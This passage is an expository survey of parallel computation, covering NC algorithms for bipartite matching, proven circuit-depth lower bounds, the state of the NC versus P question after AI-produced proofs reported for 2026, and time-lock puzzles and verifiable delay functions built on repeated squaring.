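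In 1979 László Lovász took a different approach, which tests whether a complete assignment exists by computing a determinant. The matrix has a row for each applicant, a column for each job, and a 1 wherever the applicant is qualified, with 0 everywhere else. Its determinant is a sum of products, one for each way of choosing one entry from every row and column. Half of the products have a minus sign. A product is nonzero exactly when the chosen entries form a complete assignment, but the products can cancel. If two applicants are both qualified for both jobs, the determinant is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, although two assignments exist. Lovász therefore replaced each 1 with a random number. If the numbers range up to 100 times the number of applicants and jobs, the chance of missing an existing assignment is below 1%.

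This test shows that an assignment exists but doesn't find one. If there are many assignments, workers who choose pairings independently may choose ones that conflict. In 1987 Ketan Mulmuley, Umesh Vazirani and Vijay Vazirani proved that if each pairing is given a random weight, a single assignment will probably have the lowest total weight, so the workers can all look for that one.

Removing the randomness took much longer. In 2016 Stephen Fenner, Rohit Gurjar and Thomas Thierauf found a method without random choices, but the number of processors it needs grows roughly like n<sup>log n</sup>, which is about 10<sup>30</sup> for 1,000 applicants. In June 2026, *Bipartite Matching is in NC*, by Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, proved that polynomially many processors are enough, which had been an open question since the 1980s.

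Chatterjee and colleagues' method replaces each 1 with a fixed block of numbers instead of a random number. It also adds n − 1 columns of blocks for each applicant. An assignment exists exactly when no row of the resulting matrix is a combination of the others. A parallel machine can check this quickly.

For three applicants, each block has 75 rows and 28 columns. Suppose two of the applicants are qualified for only one job between them, so no assignment is possible. Their 150 rows have nonzero entries only in the 28 columns for that job and the applicants' 112 extra columns, 140 in all. Since 150 rows cannot be independent in 140 columns, the test correctly rejects the case. If the two applicants had two possible jobs, there would be 168 columns, enough for the rows to be independent.

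The harder part is to prove that dependent rows always mean that some group of applicants has too few jobs. The proof treats the 75 multipliers for an applicant's rows as the coefficients of a polynomial. Each block requires a polynomial, or a sum of polynomials, to be zero at a run of 28 points. A nonzero polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, and Venkatesan Guruswami and Swastik Kopparty had proved a similar limit for whole families of polynomials. If a dependency involves s applicants, this limit allows fewer than 3s runs of zeros. The extra columns account for 2s of these runs, and each job open to the group accounts for one more, so the group has fewer than s jobs. Philip Hall proved in 1935 that a complete assignment fails to exist exactly when there is such a group.

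The method finds an assignment by narrowing down the possible pairings in about log n rounds. It puts weights on the pairings, and a version of the test computes the weight of the best complete assignment. For each pairing, a separate worker changes the weight by one and checks whether the best total changes. The method keeps only the pairings that belong to a best assignment. Any two assignments differ along closed loops of pairings, so only one assignment remains when no loops are left. With suitable weights, each round removes loops up to twice as long as those removed in the round before. Fenner, Gurjar and Thierauf's method had the same rounds, but they had no fast way to work out which pairings remained after each one. They therefore had to combine the weights for all the rounds into very large numbers, which is why they needed so many processors.

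The theorem covers only matching between two groups. Pairing up roommates from a single group is a matching problem in a general graph. *The Matching Problem in General Graphs is in Quasi-NC* (Svensson and Tarnawski, 2017) gives a method for this problem that makes no random choices and takes time of order (log n)³. The number of processors it needs grows like n to a power of order (log n)². For 1,000 people, that is close to 10<sup>300</sup> processors, ignoring constant factors in the exponent.

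Even for two groups, the new method is far from practical, because the matrix for 100 applicants has about ten billion rows. A month later, Kopparty and Saraf's *On the CGGRT Criterion for Detecting Bipartite Perfect Matchings in NC* gave a simpler test that reduces the number of rows to about two million. In practice, programmers do better by loosening the sequential method. *X-Wim*, a program by Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), searches for several separate chains of moves at the same time. In tests on up to 96 processor cores, its speed rose by a factor of 1.7 on average each time the number of threads doubled, which would make 64 threads about 24 times as fast as one.

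### Speed-ups for every sequential computation

Many individual tasks have shortcuts. Parallel workers can also speed up any sequential computation, but the guaranteed speedup is small unless the number of workers is astronomical. Here T is the number of sequential steps, n is the input length, and the figures for a million steps ignore constant factors.

| Method | Parallel time | Time for a million steps | Workers |
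|---|---|---|---|
| Dymond and Tompa (1985), look-up tables | √T | 1,000 | exponential in √T |
| Dymond and Tompa (1985), branching | T/log T | 50,000 | exponential in T/log T |
| Mak (1997) | εT + n, for any fixed fraction ε | 100,000 + n if ε is a tenth | polynomial in T |
| Williams (2005) | T/log T | 50,000 | polynomial in T |

The previous section described Dymond and Tompa's look-up method. Their branching method uses a machine that can split into two copies at any step. The copies can split again, so 50,000 steps can produce up to 2<sup>50,000</sup> copies.

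Part of the look-up method's speedup might come from better memory, because the parallel processors can jump to any place in memory while the sequential machine is confined to a tape. Mak (1993), in *Are Parallel Machines Always Faster Than Sequential Machines?*, settled this by giving both machines the same kind of memory. When the memory cells form a branching tree, the parallel machine still needs only about T/log T + n steps.

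Mak's later paper, *Parallelism Always Helps*, uses only polynomially many processors. It can cut the running time to a tenth or a hundredth, plus the time to read the input, but the speedup factor doesn't grow with the length of the computation. Williams, in *Parallelizing Time With Polynomial Circuits*, achieved a speedup that grows with the running time T, but only logarithmically.

Williams's construction divides a run of T steps into equal stretches, and for each stretch the workers try every possible record of what the machine might do. The number of workers is exponential in the length of a stretch, so larger speed-ups need far more workers. Stretches of about log T steps keep the number polynomial in T, but for a million steps the speed-up is then only about twentyfold, before constant factors. Skipping 1,000 steps at a time requires on the order of 2<sup>1,000</sup> workers.

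Using less memory can also shorten a run. With one worker for each possible state, as in the argument that L lies inside NC, pointer doubling traces any run of a machine with s bits of memory in about s rounds. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists an October 2026 result that T steps of a one-tape Turing machine need only about T<sup>2/5</sup> memory. Pointer doubling then takes about T<sup>2/5</sup> rounds, fewer than √T. For a million steps, this is about 250 rounds with some 10<sup>75</sup> workers, again ignoring constant factors.

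## Depth limits that have been proved

Proving a speed-up takes only one good method, but a proof of a depth limit has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. One limit is easy to prove. If every gate has two inputs, a gate in layer d can depend on at most 2<sup>d</sup> input bits, so a function that depends on all n input bits needs at least log₂ n layers, or 20 for a million bits. To get much further, theorists have had to study weakened machines: circuits that can't count, circuits without NOT gates, and parallel computers that can't read the digits of a number.

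### Circuits that cannot count

The *parity* of a string of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s. In 1981 Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved that AC0 circuits, which have constant depth and no threshold gates, cannot compute parity. Miklós Ajtai independently proved the same result.

Suppose a two-layer circuit computes parity with an OR gate that collects the results of many AND gates. Each AND gate has to check all n bits, because flipping an unchecked bit would change the parity without changing the gate's output. Each AND gate therefore outputs 1 for only one string. Half of all strings have odd parity, so the circuit needs 2<sup>n−1</sup> AND gates, or 524,288 for 20 bits.

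For deeper circuits, the proof uses *random restrictions*, which simplify the circuit by fixing most of the input bits at random. An AND gate with many inputs almost certainly receives a 0, which fixes its output at 0, and a large OR gate almost certainly receives a 1, which fixes its output at 1. Parity does not simplify in this way, because the output is still the parity of the free bits or its opposite, whatever values the fixed bits have.

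In 1986 Johan Håstad proved the *switching lemma*. Suppose we have an OR of AND gates with at most k inputs each, and we leave each input bit free with probability p and set the rest to 0 or 1 at random. We can then rewrite what remains as an AND of OR gates with fewer than s inputs each, except with probability at most (5pk)<sup>s</sup>. If the next layer up consists of AND gates, the new AND gates merge with them and the circuit loses a layer.

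Suppose a circuit has a million gates. With k = s = 40 and p = 1/400, the lemma fails for any one gate with probability at most 2<sup>−40</sup>, so the chance that it fails anywhere is at most about one in a million. Removing a layer fixes 399 of every 400 free bits. Before any layer is removed, a first round that keeps a tenth of the bits free makes the bottom gates small enough for the lemma to apply. Once only two layers remain, the bottom gates have fewer than 40 inputs, so the circuit can't compute the parity of 40 free bits. Therefore, a million gates in d layers can't compute the parity of more than about 400<sup>d−1</sup> bits, which is 160,000 for three layers.

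A circuit with d layers needs a number of gates exponential in n<sup>1/(d−1)</sup>, and circuits of roughly that size exist. With polynomially many gates, the depth must grow at least as fast as log n/log log n.

This limit doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, but parity is still easy to parallelise. A tree of XOR gates computes the parity of a million bits in 20 layers, and threshold gates need only a constant number of layers. The quantum counterpart of the theorem took much longer to prove. In *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) lists it among OpenAI's October results and dates the question to 1999.

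Random restrictions do not work on circuits with threshold gates. About half of the fixed bits will be 1, so a majority gate usually still depends on the free bits if enough of them remain. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich gave a more general reason why such proofs do not extend to stronger circuits. A proof like Håstad's provides an efficient test that distinguishes functions that weak circuits compute from random functions. Cryptographers believe that TC0 circuits can compute functions that look random to every efficient test. If so, no proof of this kind can show that a problem lies outside TC0.

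The known limits for threshold circuits are therefore much weaker. Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks proved in 1997 that d layers of threshold gates need at least n<sup>1+ε</sup> wires to compute parity, where ε shrinks exponentially as d grows. In 2019 Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed that a bound of almost this form would separate TC0 from NC1. It would have to hold with ε shrinking at an arbitrarily slow exponential rate, and for one of the hardest problems in NC1, such as working out where five cups end up after a long list of shuffles.

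### Circuits without NOT gates

A circuit without NOT gates is called *monotone*, because changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change its output from 1 to 0. Many natural problems have this property. For example, adding a street to a map never removes a route.

In 1988 Mauricio Karchmer and Avi Wigderson described circuit depth in terms of a two-player game. Alice has an input for which a monotone function is 1, and Bob has one for which it is 0. They exchange bits until they agree on a position where Alice's input has a 1 and Bob's has a 0. The number of bits they need in the worst case is exactly the depth of the shallowest monotone circuit of two-input gates that computes the function.

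To turn a circuit into a strategy, the players start at its output gate, which is 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob. If it is an OR gate, both of its inputs are 0 for Bob and at least one is 1 for Alice, so Alice uses one bit to name an input that is 1 for her. If it is an AND gate, Bob names an input that is 0 for him. The players move to the chosen gate and repeat this until they reach an input bit. Conversely, any strategy becomes a circuit if we replace Alice's choices with OR gates and Bob's with AND gates.

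For the route problem, Alice has a route of, say, 1,024 streets, and Bob has a map on which the destination is unreachable. Somewhere along her route, a street leads from a place that is reachable on Bob's map to one that isn't, so his map must lack that street. To find it, Alice names the middle place on her route, which takes about 10 bits, and Bob replies with one bit to say whether it is reachable. Each round halves the stretch left to search, so ten rounds and about 110 bits are enough. Karchmer and Wigderson proved that no strategy is substantially better. Without NOT gates, finding a route therefore requires depth of order (log n)², which repeated squaring of the table of streets achieves.

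In 1997, Ran Raz and Pierre McKenzie proved that monotone circuits need depth of at least some fixed power of n to solve Cook's path systems, the P-complete problem of deduction with two-premise rules. A monotone circuit of polynomial size can solve the problem by making repeated passes through the rules. The monotone counterparts of NC and P are therefore different, and deduction is inherently sequential for monotone circuits.

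Raz and McKenzie's proof starts with a single searcher and a pyramid of statements, each resting on the two below it. The bottom row is true and the top statement is false, so somewhere a false statement rests on two true ones. If the searcher can look up only one statement at a time, the number of look-ups needed to find that place is proportional to the pyramid's height. Raz and McKenzie split each look-up between the two players. Bob has a long table of bits for each statement, and Alice knows which entry gives its truth value. They proved that the players can do essentially no better than imitate the searcher, with Alice sending a position for every look-up.

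A depth limit for monotone circuits is not strong evidence that NC and P differ, because the limit may not hold once NOT gates are allowed. Bipartite matching is an example. In the early 1990s Raz and Wigderson proved that monotone circuits need depth proportional to n to match n applicants with n jobs, however many gates they have. With NOT gates, the method that Chatterjee and colleagues published in June 2026 needs a depth of only a power of log n.

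NOT gates also make the game much easier, because the players can then name any position where their inputs differ, no matter who has the 1. If they may make random choices and occasional mistakes, they can do this quickly for every function. With strings of a million bits, they compare short random fingerprints of the first halves to find a half that differs, then repeat this on that half. Twenty rounds with 10-bit fingerprints take about 220 bits and succeed about 98% of the time. The proof for matching holds even when players make random choices, so it cannot extend to circuits with NOT gates. A proof for unrestricted circuits has to use the fact that the players must never be wrong.

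### Machines that cannot read digits

In 1999 Ketan Mulmuley proved a depth limit for a much more realistic machine. Its processors share a memory and can add, subtract, multiply and compare whole numbers, but cannot access a number's individual bits. These operations are enough for the standard fast parallel methods for sorting, finding shortest paths and computing determinants.

Mulmuley proved limits for a parallel machine that cannot read the individual bits of numbers. On this machine, finding the cheapest way to send goods through a network of n points, a P-complete problem, takes at least about √n steps, even with a number of processors exponential in √n. A similar limit holds for finding the largest flow. A single processor can solve both problems in polynomial time without reading bits, so they are inherently sequential on this machine.

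To see where √n comes from, suppose the cost of each link changes linearly with a number λ. A graph of the lowest total cost against λ consists of straight pieces, and for some networks the number of pieces is exponential in n. The machine has to behave differently on different pieces.

Every number the machine computes is a polynomial in λ. Multiplication at most doubles the degree, so after t steps the degree is at most 2<sup>t</sup>. A comparison can change its outcome only where some polynomial is zero, and that polynomial has at most 2<sup>t</sup> zeros. With 2<sup>t</sup> processors, each step therefore divides any range of λ into at most about 4<sup>t</sup> parts, and t steps produce at most about 4<sup>t²</sup>. Producing exponentially many parts requires t² to be at least proportional to n. Mulmuley's full proof also accounts for the inputs being whole numbers of limited length.

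This argument fails if the machine can read bits. A polynomial of degree 20 changes sign at most 20 times, but the last bit of a number changes a million times as the number goes from zero to a million, and an ordinary computer can read that bit in one step. Fast parallel algorithms use this ability. The 1987 matching method of Mulmuley, Vazirani and Vazirani represents a weight w as 2<sup>w</sup> and finds the lowest total weight by checking how many times 2 divides a determinant.

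Mulmuley's theorem is better evidence for NC ≠ P than the monotone bounds, because it covers most of the techniques people would naturally try on such problems. But it depends on inputs with long numbers. In the 1980s, Richard Karp, Eli Upfal and Wigderson had already found a fast randomized parallel method for finding a maximum flow when the capacities are small.

### Unrestricted circuits

The best lower bound proved on the depth needed for a problem in P has long been about 3 log₂ n, for circuits of two-input AND and OR gates with NOT gates allowed. The table shows how far this bound is from separating the classes.

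| Depth that some problem in P requires | For a million input bits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| log₂ n | 20 | immediate |
| about 3 log₂ n | 60 | proved in 1998 |
| (log₂ n)² | 400 | would prove NC1 ≠ P |
| √n | 1,000 | would prove NC ≠ P |

A lower bound on the circuit depth of a problem in P would separate NC1 from P if it eventually exceeded every fixed multiple of log n. To separate NC from P, the bound would have to exceed every fixed power of log n.

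The record comes from a bound on *formulas*, circuits in which each gate's output is used only once. We can turn a circuit of depth D into a formula by copying every gate that is used more than once. The formula then reads input bits at most 2<sup>D</sup> times in total. If every formula for a function has to read input bits about n³ times, every circuit for it has depth at least about log₂ n³ = 3 log₂ n.

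Alexander Andreev had designed a suitable function in 1987. Half of its input is a table that defines a function g of about log₂ n bits. Andreev's function divides the other half into about log₂ n blocks and applies g to their parities. Most choices of g are so irregular that every formula for g reads at least about n bits, counting repeated reads and ignoring logarithmic factors.

Håstad proved in 1998 that fixing all but a fraction p of the bits at random shrinks a formula to about p² of its size. If roughly one bit in each block stays free, p is about 1/n, and the formula still has to compute g. Its size must therefore still be about n, so before the bits were fixed it was about n × n² = n³. This method can't give a higher power because the input has room for a table of only about n entries, which limits how hard g can be, and because some formulas shrink only to about p² of their size.

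Karchmer, Raz and Wigderson suggested another approach in the early 1990s. They conjectured that when one function takes the outputs of another as its inputs, the combined function requires roughly the sum of their depths. If so, composing functions repeatedly would give a problem in P that requires depth of about (log n)²/log log n, which is enough to separate NC1 from P but not NC from P.

### The results of autumn 2026

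The AI-generated proofs of autumn 2026 include several lower bounds that theorists had not expected to see for a long time, but the main ones apply to work rather than depth.

The proof of VP ≠ VNP concerns the *permanent* of a matrix, which is the determinant without its minus signs. Anthropic proved that algebraic circuits for the permanent of an n × n matrix must have size at least 2 to a power of order (log n)<sup>4/3</sup>. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI released its own proof the same day, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, but slowly. For n = 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors, Anthropic's bound is about 2<sup>54</sup>, which is less than n³. The best known circuits have about 2<sup>n</sup> gates.

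This result does not show that anything is inherently sequential. The degree-halving method of Valiant and colleagues gives every polynomial in VP a circuit of polynomial size with depth of order (log n)². The permanent is hard because it needs too many gates. D layers of two-input gates leading to one output contain fewer than 2<sup>D</sup> gates, so the theorem implies a depth of at least order (log n)<sup>4/3</sup>. But this bound follows from the amount of work, and theorists do not expect the permanent to be in P.

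Algebraic circuits may also be much weaker than ordinary ones. *Computational Complexity* points out that a randomized method can quickly check whether an algebraic circuit of this kind always outputs 0. But checking this for even a two-layer circuit of AND and OR gates is as hard as any problem in NP.

For decades, the best lower bounds on the size of ordinary circuits for problems in P were small multiples of n, most recently about 3.1n. OpenAI's November paper on matrix multiplication contains a proof that *element distinctness*, the problem of checking whether all the words in a list are different, needs circuits larger than any fixed multiple of n. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) credits the complexity theorists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams with drawing attention to this consequence.

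OpenAI's computer-checked proof covers a related type of network, and the audit adds a computer-checked translation to ordinary circuits. For a list of 2<sup>w</sup> words of 2w bits each, with n bits in total, the number of two-input gates must grow at least like n(log n)<sup>η</sup> for some positive η, though the proof doesn't give its value.

The new bound is a breakthrough for circuit size, but element distinctness is very easy to parallelise. If gates may take any number of inputs, a circuit can compare all pairs of words at once and combine the results in a constant number of layers, so the problem is in AC0. The size bound implies a lower bound on depth of only slightly more than log₂ n, well below the record of 3 log₂ n.

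OpenAI's October proof that L equals BPL, the version of L that allows random choices, doesn't affect depth limits either, because every problem in BPL was already known to have a fast parallel solution. Aaronson writes that the result was never in serious doubt.

None of these results separates NC from P or TC0 from NC1, so both questions remain open.

### How much trust NC ≠ P deserves

The main evidence for NC ≠ P is that attempts to refute it have failed. The same was true of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which turned out to be false in October 2026.

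The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition requires at least one of three variables to have a stated value. Trying every combination takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed c above zero, every method takes at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, reported OpenAI's refutation on October 27. Anthropic also published a refutation, and a month later the consultant John D. Cook (2026) described a simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

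This is a reason to trust NC ≠ P somewhat less, but the two claims differ in how much it takes to refute them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis specified a precise rate of growth. A method can beat 2<sup>cn</sup> for every c and still take more than polynomial time, so refuting the hypothesis is compatible with P ≠ NP. Refuting NC ≠ P would require reducing the time for every problem in P from a power of n to a power of log n, using only polynomially many processors.

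The closer parallel to the Exponential Time Hypothesis is the assumption behind Condon's strict P-completeness, that some problem in P has no polynomial speed-up. A modest polynomial speed-up for every problem in P would refute this assumption but not NC ≠ P, so estimates that depend on an exact exponent, such as √n rounds for square circuits, deserve much less confidence than NC ≠ P.

Experts have also overestimated how fast algorithms can be. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that multiplying n × n matrices would take only about n² steps. OpenAI's lower bound of about n<sup>2.25</sup> refuted this for arithmetic circuits, but according to Computational Complexity, nobody has proved such a bound for ordinary circuits.

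The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis only slightly lowered Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP, from 97% to 95%, and the proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96%. NC ≠ P is a related but separate claim, so these numbers don't transfer to it directly.

Theorists disagree more about how soon a proof might come. On November 25 Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". OpenAI had just proved a lower bound on matrix multiplication, and he had never expected such a bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

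Eight days later, Fortnow wrote on the Computational Complexity blog that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Such a proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and he saw no good way to do that. A reader replied that AI might soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months, and that mathematicians had eventually proved other statements that once looked hopeless.

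The reader's point is a good reason to doubt any forecast that spans a lifetime. But Fortnow is right that nobody has yet shown how to extend the new proofs of VP ≠ VNP to ordinary circuits, which work on bits. Aaronson thinks these proofs should avoid the obstacle that Razborov and Rudich identified, because the proofs use *diagonalization*, which constructs a function that differs from everything a given class of circuits can compute.

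Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle whether NC equals P. It would show that some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no efficient algorithm, but every problem with an efficient algorithm might still have a fast parallel one.

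## Puzzles built to need a fixed number of sequential steps

Cryptographers sometimes need a task that takes a set amount of time no matter how many machines an opponent owns. They have to rely on functions with no known shortcut, but they can try to work out what a shortcut would require.

### Repeated squaring

Someone might want to seal a bid until an auction closes, or a diary for fifty years. One idea is to encrypt the text with a key just short enough that a computer could try every possible key in about the time wanted. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, rejected this because a thousand computers can try a thousand keys at once, and a lucky guess can end the search early. They wanted a task that, like pregnancy, can't be finished sooner by dividing it among more workers.

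In their *time-lock puzzle*, the maker multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes the product n along with a number t. The solver starts with 2, squares it, keeps only the remainder after dividing by n (written "mod n"), and repeats this t times. Each squaring doubles the exponent, so the result is 2<sup>2<sup>t</sup></sup> mod n. The maker uses this number to hide the key to the message.

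With n = 77 and t = 10, the ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16.

The maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can skip almost all of this work by calculating (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. By Euler's theorem, any number that shares no prime factor with 77 leaves a remainder of 1 when raised to the 60th power and divided by 77. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, which is 17 × 60 + 4. The 17 blocks of 60 each contribute a factor of 1, so the answer is 2<sup>4</sup> = 16.

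The toy puzzle is flawed because its numbers repeat every four squarings, a pattern a solver could notice. Rivest and colleagues expect randomly chosen large primes to avoid early repetition with overwhelming probability. The maker needs only about 2,100 multiplications for a puzzle with a 2,048-bit n and 80 trillion squarings.

The delay starts only when someone begins to compute. If a puzzle takes a dedicated computer ten years to solve and nobody starts for five years, the message stays hidden for about fifteen.

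### The LCS35 puzzle

In April 1999 Ron Rivest published a time-lock puzzle for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. He designed it to take 35 years to solve, and the solution would open a time capsule. He explained how he chose the puzzle's length in a 2019 talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. A 1999 computer running Java could do about 3,000 squarings a second. Rivest assumed that computers would get 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after, or about 65 times faster in all. A solver who kept moving the calculation to newer computers could then do about 80 trillion squarings in 35 years, so he set t to that number.

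Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, found the answer on April 15, 2019, after using one core of an ordinary desktop processor for a little over three years. A group called Cryptophage finished on May 10, after only two months. They used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits can be configured for a single algorithm. The running times imply these approximate speeds:

| Machine | Squarings per second | Time for the whole puzzle |
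|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer with Java | 3,000 | 850 years |
| Fabrot's desktop | 780,000 | 3 years and 3 months |
| Cryptophage's chip | 15 million | 2 months |

Both solvers performed every squaring. In MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Rivest says that the challenge of doing all the squarings "remains unbroken", but that the resources needed for each one fell much further than predicted. The forecast was off by 15 years because it underestimated serial speed, but its assumption that extra machines would not help was correct.

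Wired's *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle* (2019) reports that Fabrot told only very close friends about the attempt, for fear that someone with a more powerful processor would finish first. A rival with a thousand desktops like Fabrot's would also have needed more than three years.

Parallelism can still help within each step. Squaring a 2,048-bit number involves many small multiplications that a chip can do at the same time. This gain is limited because an output bit that depends on all 2,048 input bits needs at least 11 layers of two-input gates, and the next squaring can't finish without the previous result.

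Rivest's replacement puzzle requires 2<sup>56</sup> squarings, about 900 times as many as the original. ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019) gives the length of its modulus n as 3,072 bits. MIT expects the puzzle to take at least 15 years to solve. At the speed of Cryptophage's chip it would take about 150 years, even without allowing for the longer numbers. Solving it by 2034 would therefore require a single chip at least ten times as fast.

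### Iterating a random function

Nobody has proved that repeated squaring has no shortcut, but an idealised version of the hash chain from the first section provably has none. Suppose a function H assigns each 256-bit string an independent random 256-bit output, and the only way to learn an output is to query the function. Starting from a string x<sub>0</sub>, the solver has to find x<sub>1</sub> = H(x<sub>0</sub>), then x<sub>2</sub> = H(x<sub>1</sub>), and so on up to x<sub>t</sub>. In each round, the solver may query any number of strings at once.

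Until the solver queries x<sub>5</sub>, the answers to other queries give no information about x<sub>6</sub>, which could be any of 2<sup>256</sup> strings. The solver can therefore query x<sub>6</sub> in the same round as x<sub>5</sub>, or earlier, only by guessing it. Finding x<sub>t</sub> in fewer than t rounds takes at least one such guess somewhere along the chain. With 2<sup>40</sup> links and 2<sup>100</sup> queries in all, the chance of success is at most about 2<sup>140</sup>/2<sup>256</sup>, or 1 in 2<sup>116</sup>. The chain could also loop back to an earlier string, but this is even less likely.

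This proof relies on no unproved assumptions, and even the person who sets the task has no shortcut. But the strings must be long. If they had only 20 bits, about a million queries would reveal the whole function, and the workers could build the doubling tables described earlier.

The proof doesn't cover methods that exploit the details of a real hash function such as SHA-256, which is a short program that anyone can read. If NC equalled P, chains of such functions would have fast parallel solutions. Cryptographers widely believe that no practical shortcut exists for SHA-256, but no one has proved this.

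### Checking that the steps were done

Checking the end of a hash chain seems to require recomputing the whole chain. *Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2019) describes a partial remedy in which the solver also publishes some intermediate strings. If these divide a chain of a billion steps into 1,000 equal stretches, 1,000 workers can each check one simultaneously. The check then takes a million rounds instead of the billion needed to produce the chain, though the total work is still a billion steps.

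Checking only a few random links would take less computation but would make cheating easy. A solver could invent 999 intermediate strings and have 1,000 workers compute the stretches between them simultaneously. Only 999 of the billion links would be wrong, so a few random checks would almost certainly miss them.

*Proofs of sequential work*, which Mohammad Mahmoody, Tal Moran and Salil Vadhan introduced in 2013, prevent this by making each string depend on several earlier ones. The solver first commits to every string by publishing a short fingerprint of them all. The checker then picks strings at random, and the solver reveals each one along with the strings it depends on. If at least a tenth of the strings are wrong, the chance that 100 checks miss all the wrong ones is at most about 1 in 38,000. If fewer are wrong, the pattern of dependencies guarantees that the correct strings still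 contain a long chain, which the solver must have computed in sequence.

A solver can usually change a few strings and still pass the check, so many different outputs are acceptable. That doesn't matter if the only aim is to show that time has passed, but it makes the puzzle unsuitable for running a lottery.

Boneh and colleagues consider a lottery that uses closing stock prices to pick its winner. A trader who can push ten of the prices up or down at the last second can choose from 1,024 outcomes. If computing the winner takes an hour of sequential steps, the trader can still test all 1,024 combinations in parallel, but will get the results only after the market has closed. The lottery also needs a single valid result that everyone can check quickly. Boneh and colleagues call a function with these properties a *verifiable delay function*. It takes t sequential steps to compute, its output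 can be checked in time polynomial in log t, and finding a second output that passes the check is infeasible.

*Efficient verifiable delay functions* (Wesolowski, 2018) builds a verifiable delay function from repeated squaring, as Krzysztof Pietrzak did independently. In Wesolowski's method, the solver announces an answer, and the checker then picks a random prime. In the toy puzzle, suppose the prime is 3. Dividing the exponent 1,024 by 3 gives 341 with remainder 1, so the solver sends 2<sup>341</sup> mod 77, which is 46. The checker cubes 46 to get 97,336, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 77. The checker then multiplies this 8 by 2<sup>1</sup>, using the remainder 1 as the exponent. The result, 16, matches the announced answer.

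For a real puzzle the prime is much larger, but the checker still needs only the remainder of 2<sup>t</sup> after division by it, which takes about log t steps. To get a false answer accepted, the solver would have to find a root mod n whose degree is the checker's prime. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible for anyone who doesn't know the factors of n. The lottery's organiser mustn't know them either, since anyone who does can work out the winner early.

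Even a valid proof shows only how many steps were computed, not how long they took. For a lottery, a longer chain can make up for an opponent with a chip ten times as fast. The same advantage is more serious when people use a chain's length to show how old a record is. Boneh and colleagues point out that a forger with such a chip could make a false history look older than the true one after working on it for more than a tenth of the true history's age.

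### Factoring and repeated squaring

Anyone who can factor n can skip the squarings, and there is strong evidence that skipping them requires being able to factor n.

The toy puzzle shows why. Suppose a solver discovers that 2<sup>1,024</sup> and 2<sup>4</sup> leave the same remainder mod 77. Then 2<sup>1,020</sup> leaves a remainder of 1. Halving the exponent gives 2<sup>510</sup>, which also leaves 1, and halving it again gives 2<sup>255</sup>, which leaves 43. So 43² − 1 = 42 × 44 is a multiple of 77, although neither 42 nor 44 is. Each must therefore contain one of 77's prime factors, 7 in 42 and 11 in 44.

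That argument covers only shortcuts that use a smaller exponent. Rotem and Segev (2020), in *Generically Speeding-Up Repeated Squaring is Equivalent to Factoring*, considered every method that only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides remainders and tests whether they are equal. They proved that any such method that saves even one of the t sequential steps and succeeds on a noticeable share of starting numbers yields an efficient way to factor n. This is true even if the solver has polynomially many processors and can prepare before learning the starting number.

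The proof extends the earlier argument that repeated squaring gives a polynomial whose degree is too high to reach in fewer than t rounds. If a faster method still gives the same results as repeated squaring for many starting numbers, the match depends on the hidden factors of n, and the proof shows how to extract them.

Like Mulmuley's machines in the previous section, these methods can't read the digits of a number, and some tasks are much easier for methods that can. The *Jacobi symbol*, a value of 1, 0 or −1 assigned to each number mod n, is easy to compute from the digits, but computing it with only the restricted operations is as hard as factoring. Rotem and Segev reply that this example is less relevant to delay functions because its output isn't a remainder mod n. They also describe an independent proof that lets the solver read digits but requires it to show how the answer arises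 by multiplying earlier numbers. There too, any speed-up of repeated squaring leads to the factors.

The delay therefore depends mainly on how hard it is to factor n, and extra machines help with factoring because the slowest stage of the best known method divides easily among many computers. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number in September, by coordinating computing capacity rather than finding a new algorithm. The modulus of LCS35 has more than 600 digits, far out of reach of this approach. A large enough quantum computer could factor it efficiently, but nobody has built one.

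On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about mathematical weaknesses the two companies had separately found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods and said the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. A day later, Johnson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'* that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards or said whether the findings weaken or completely break them.

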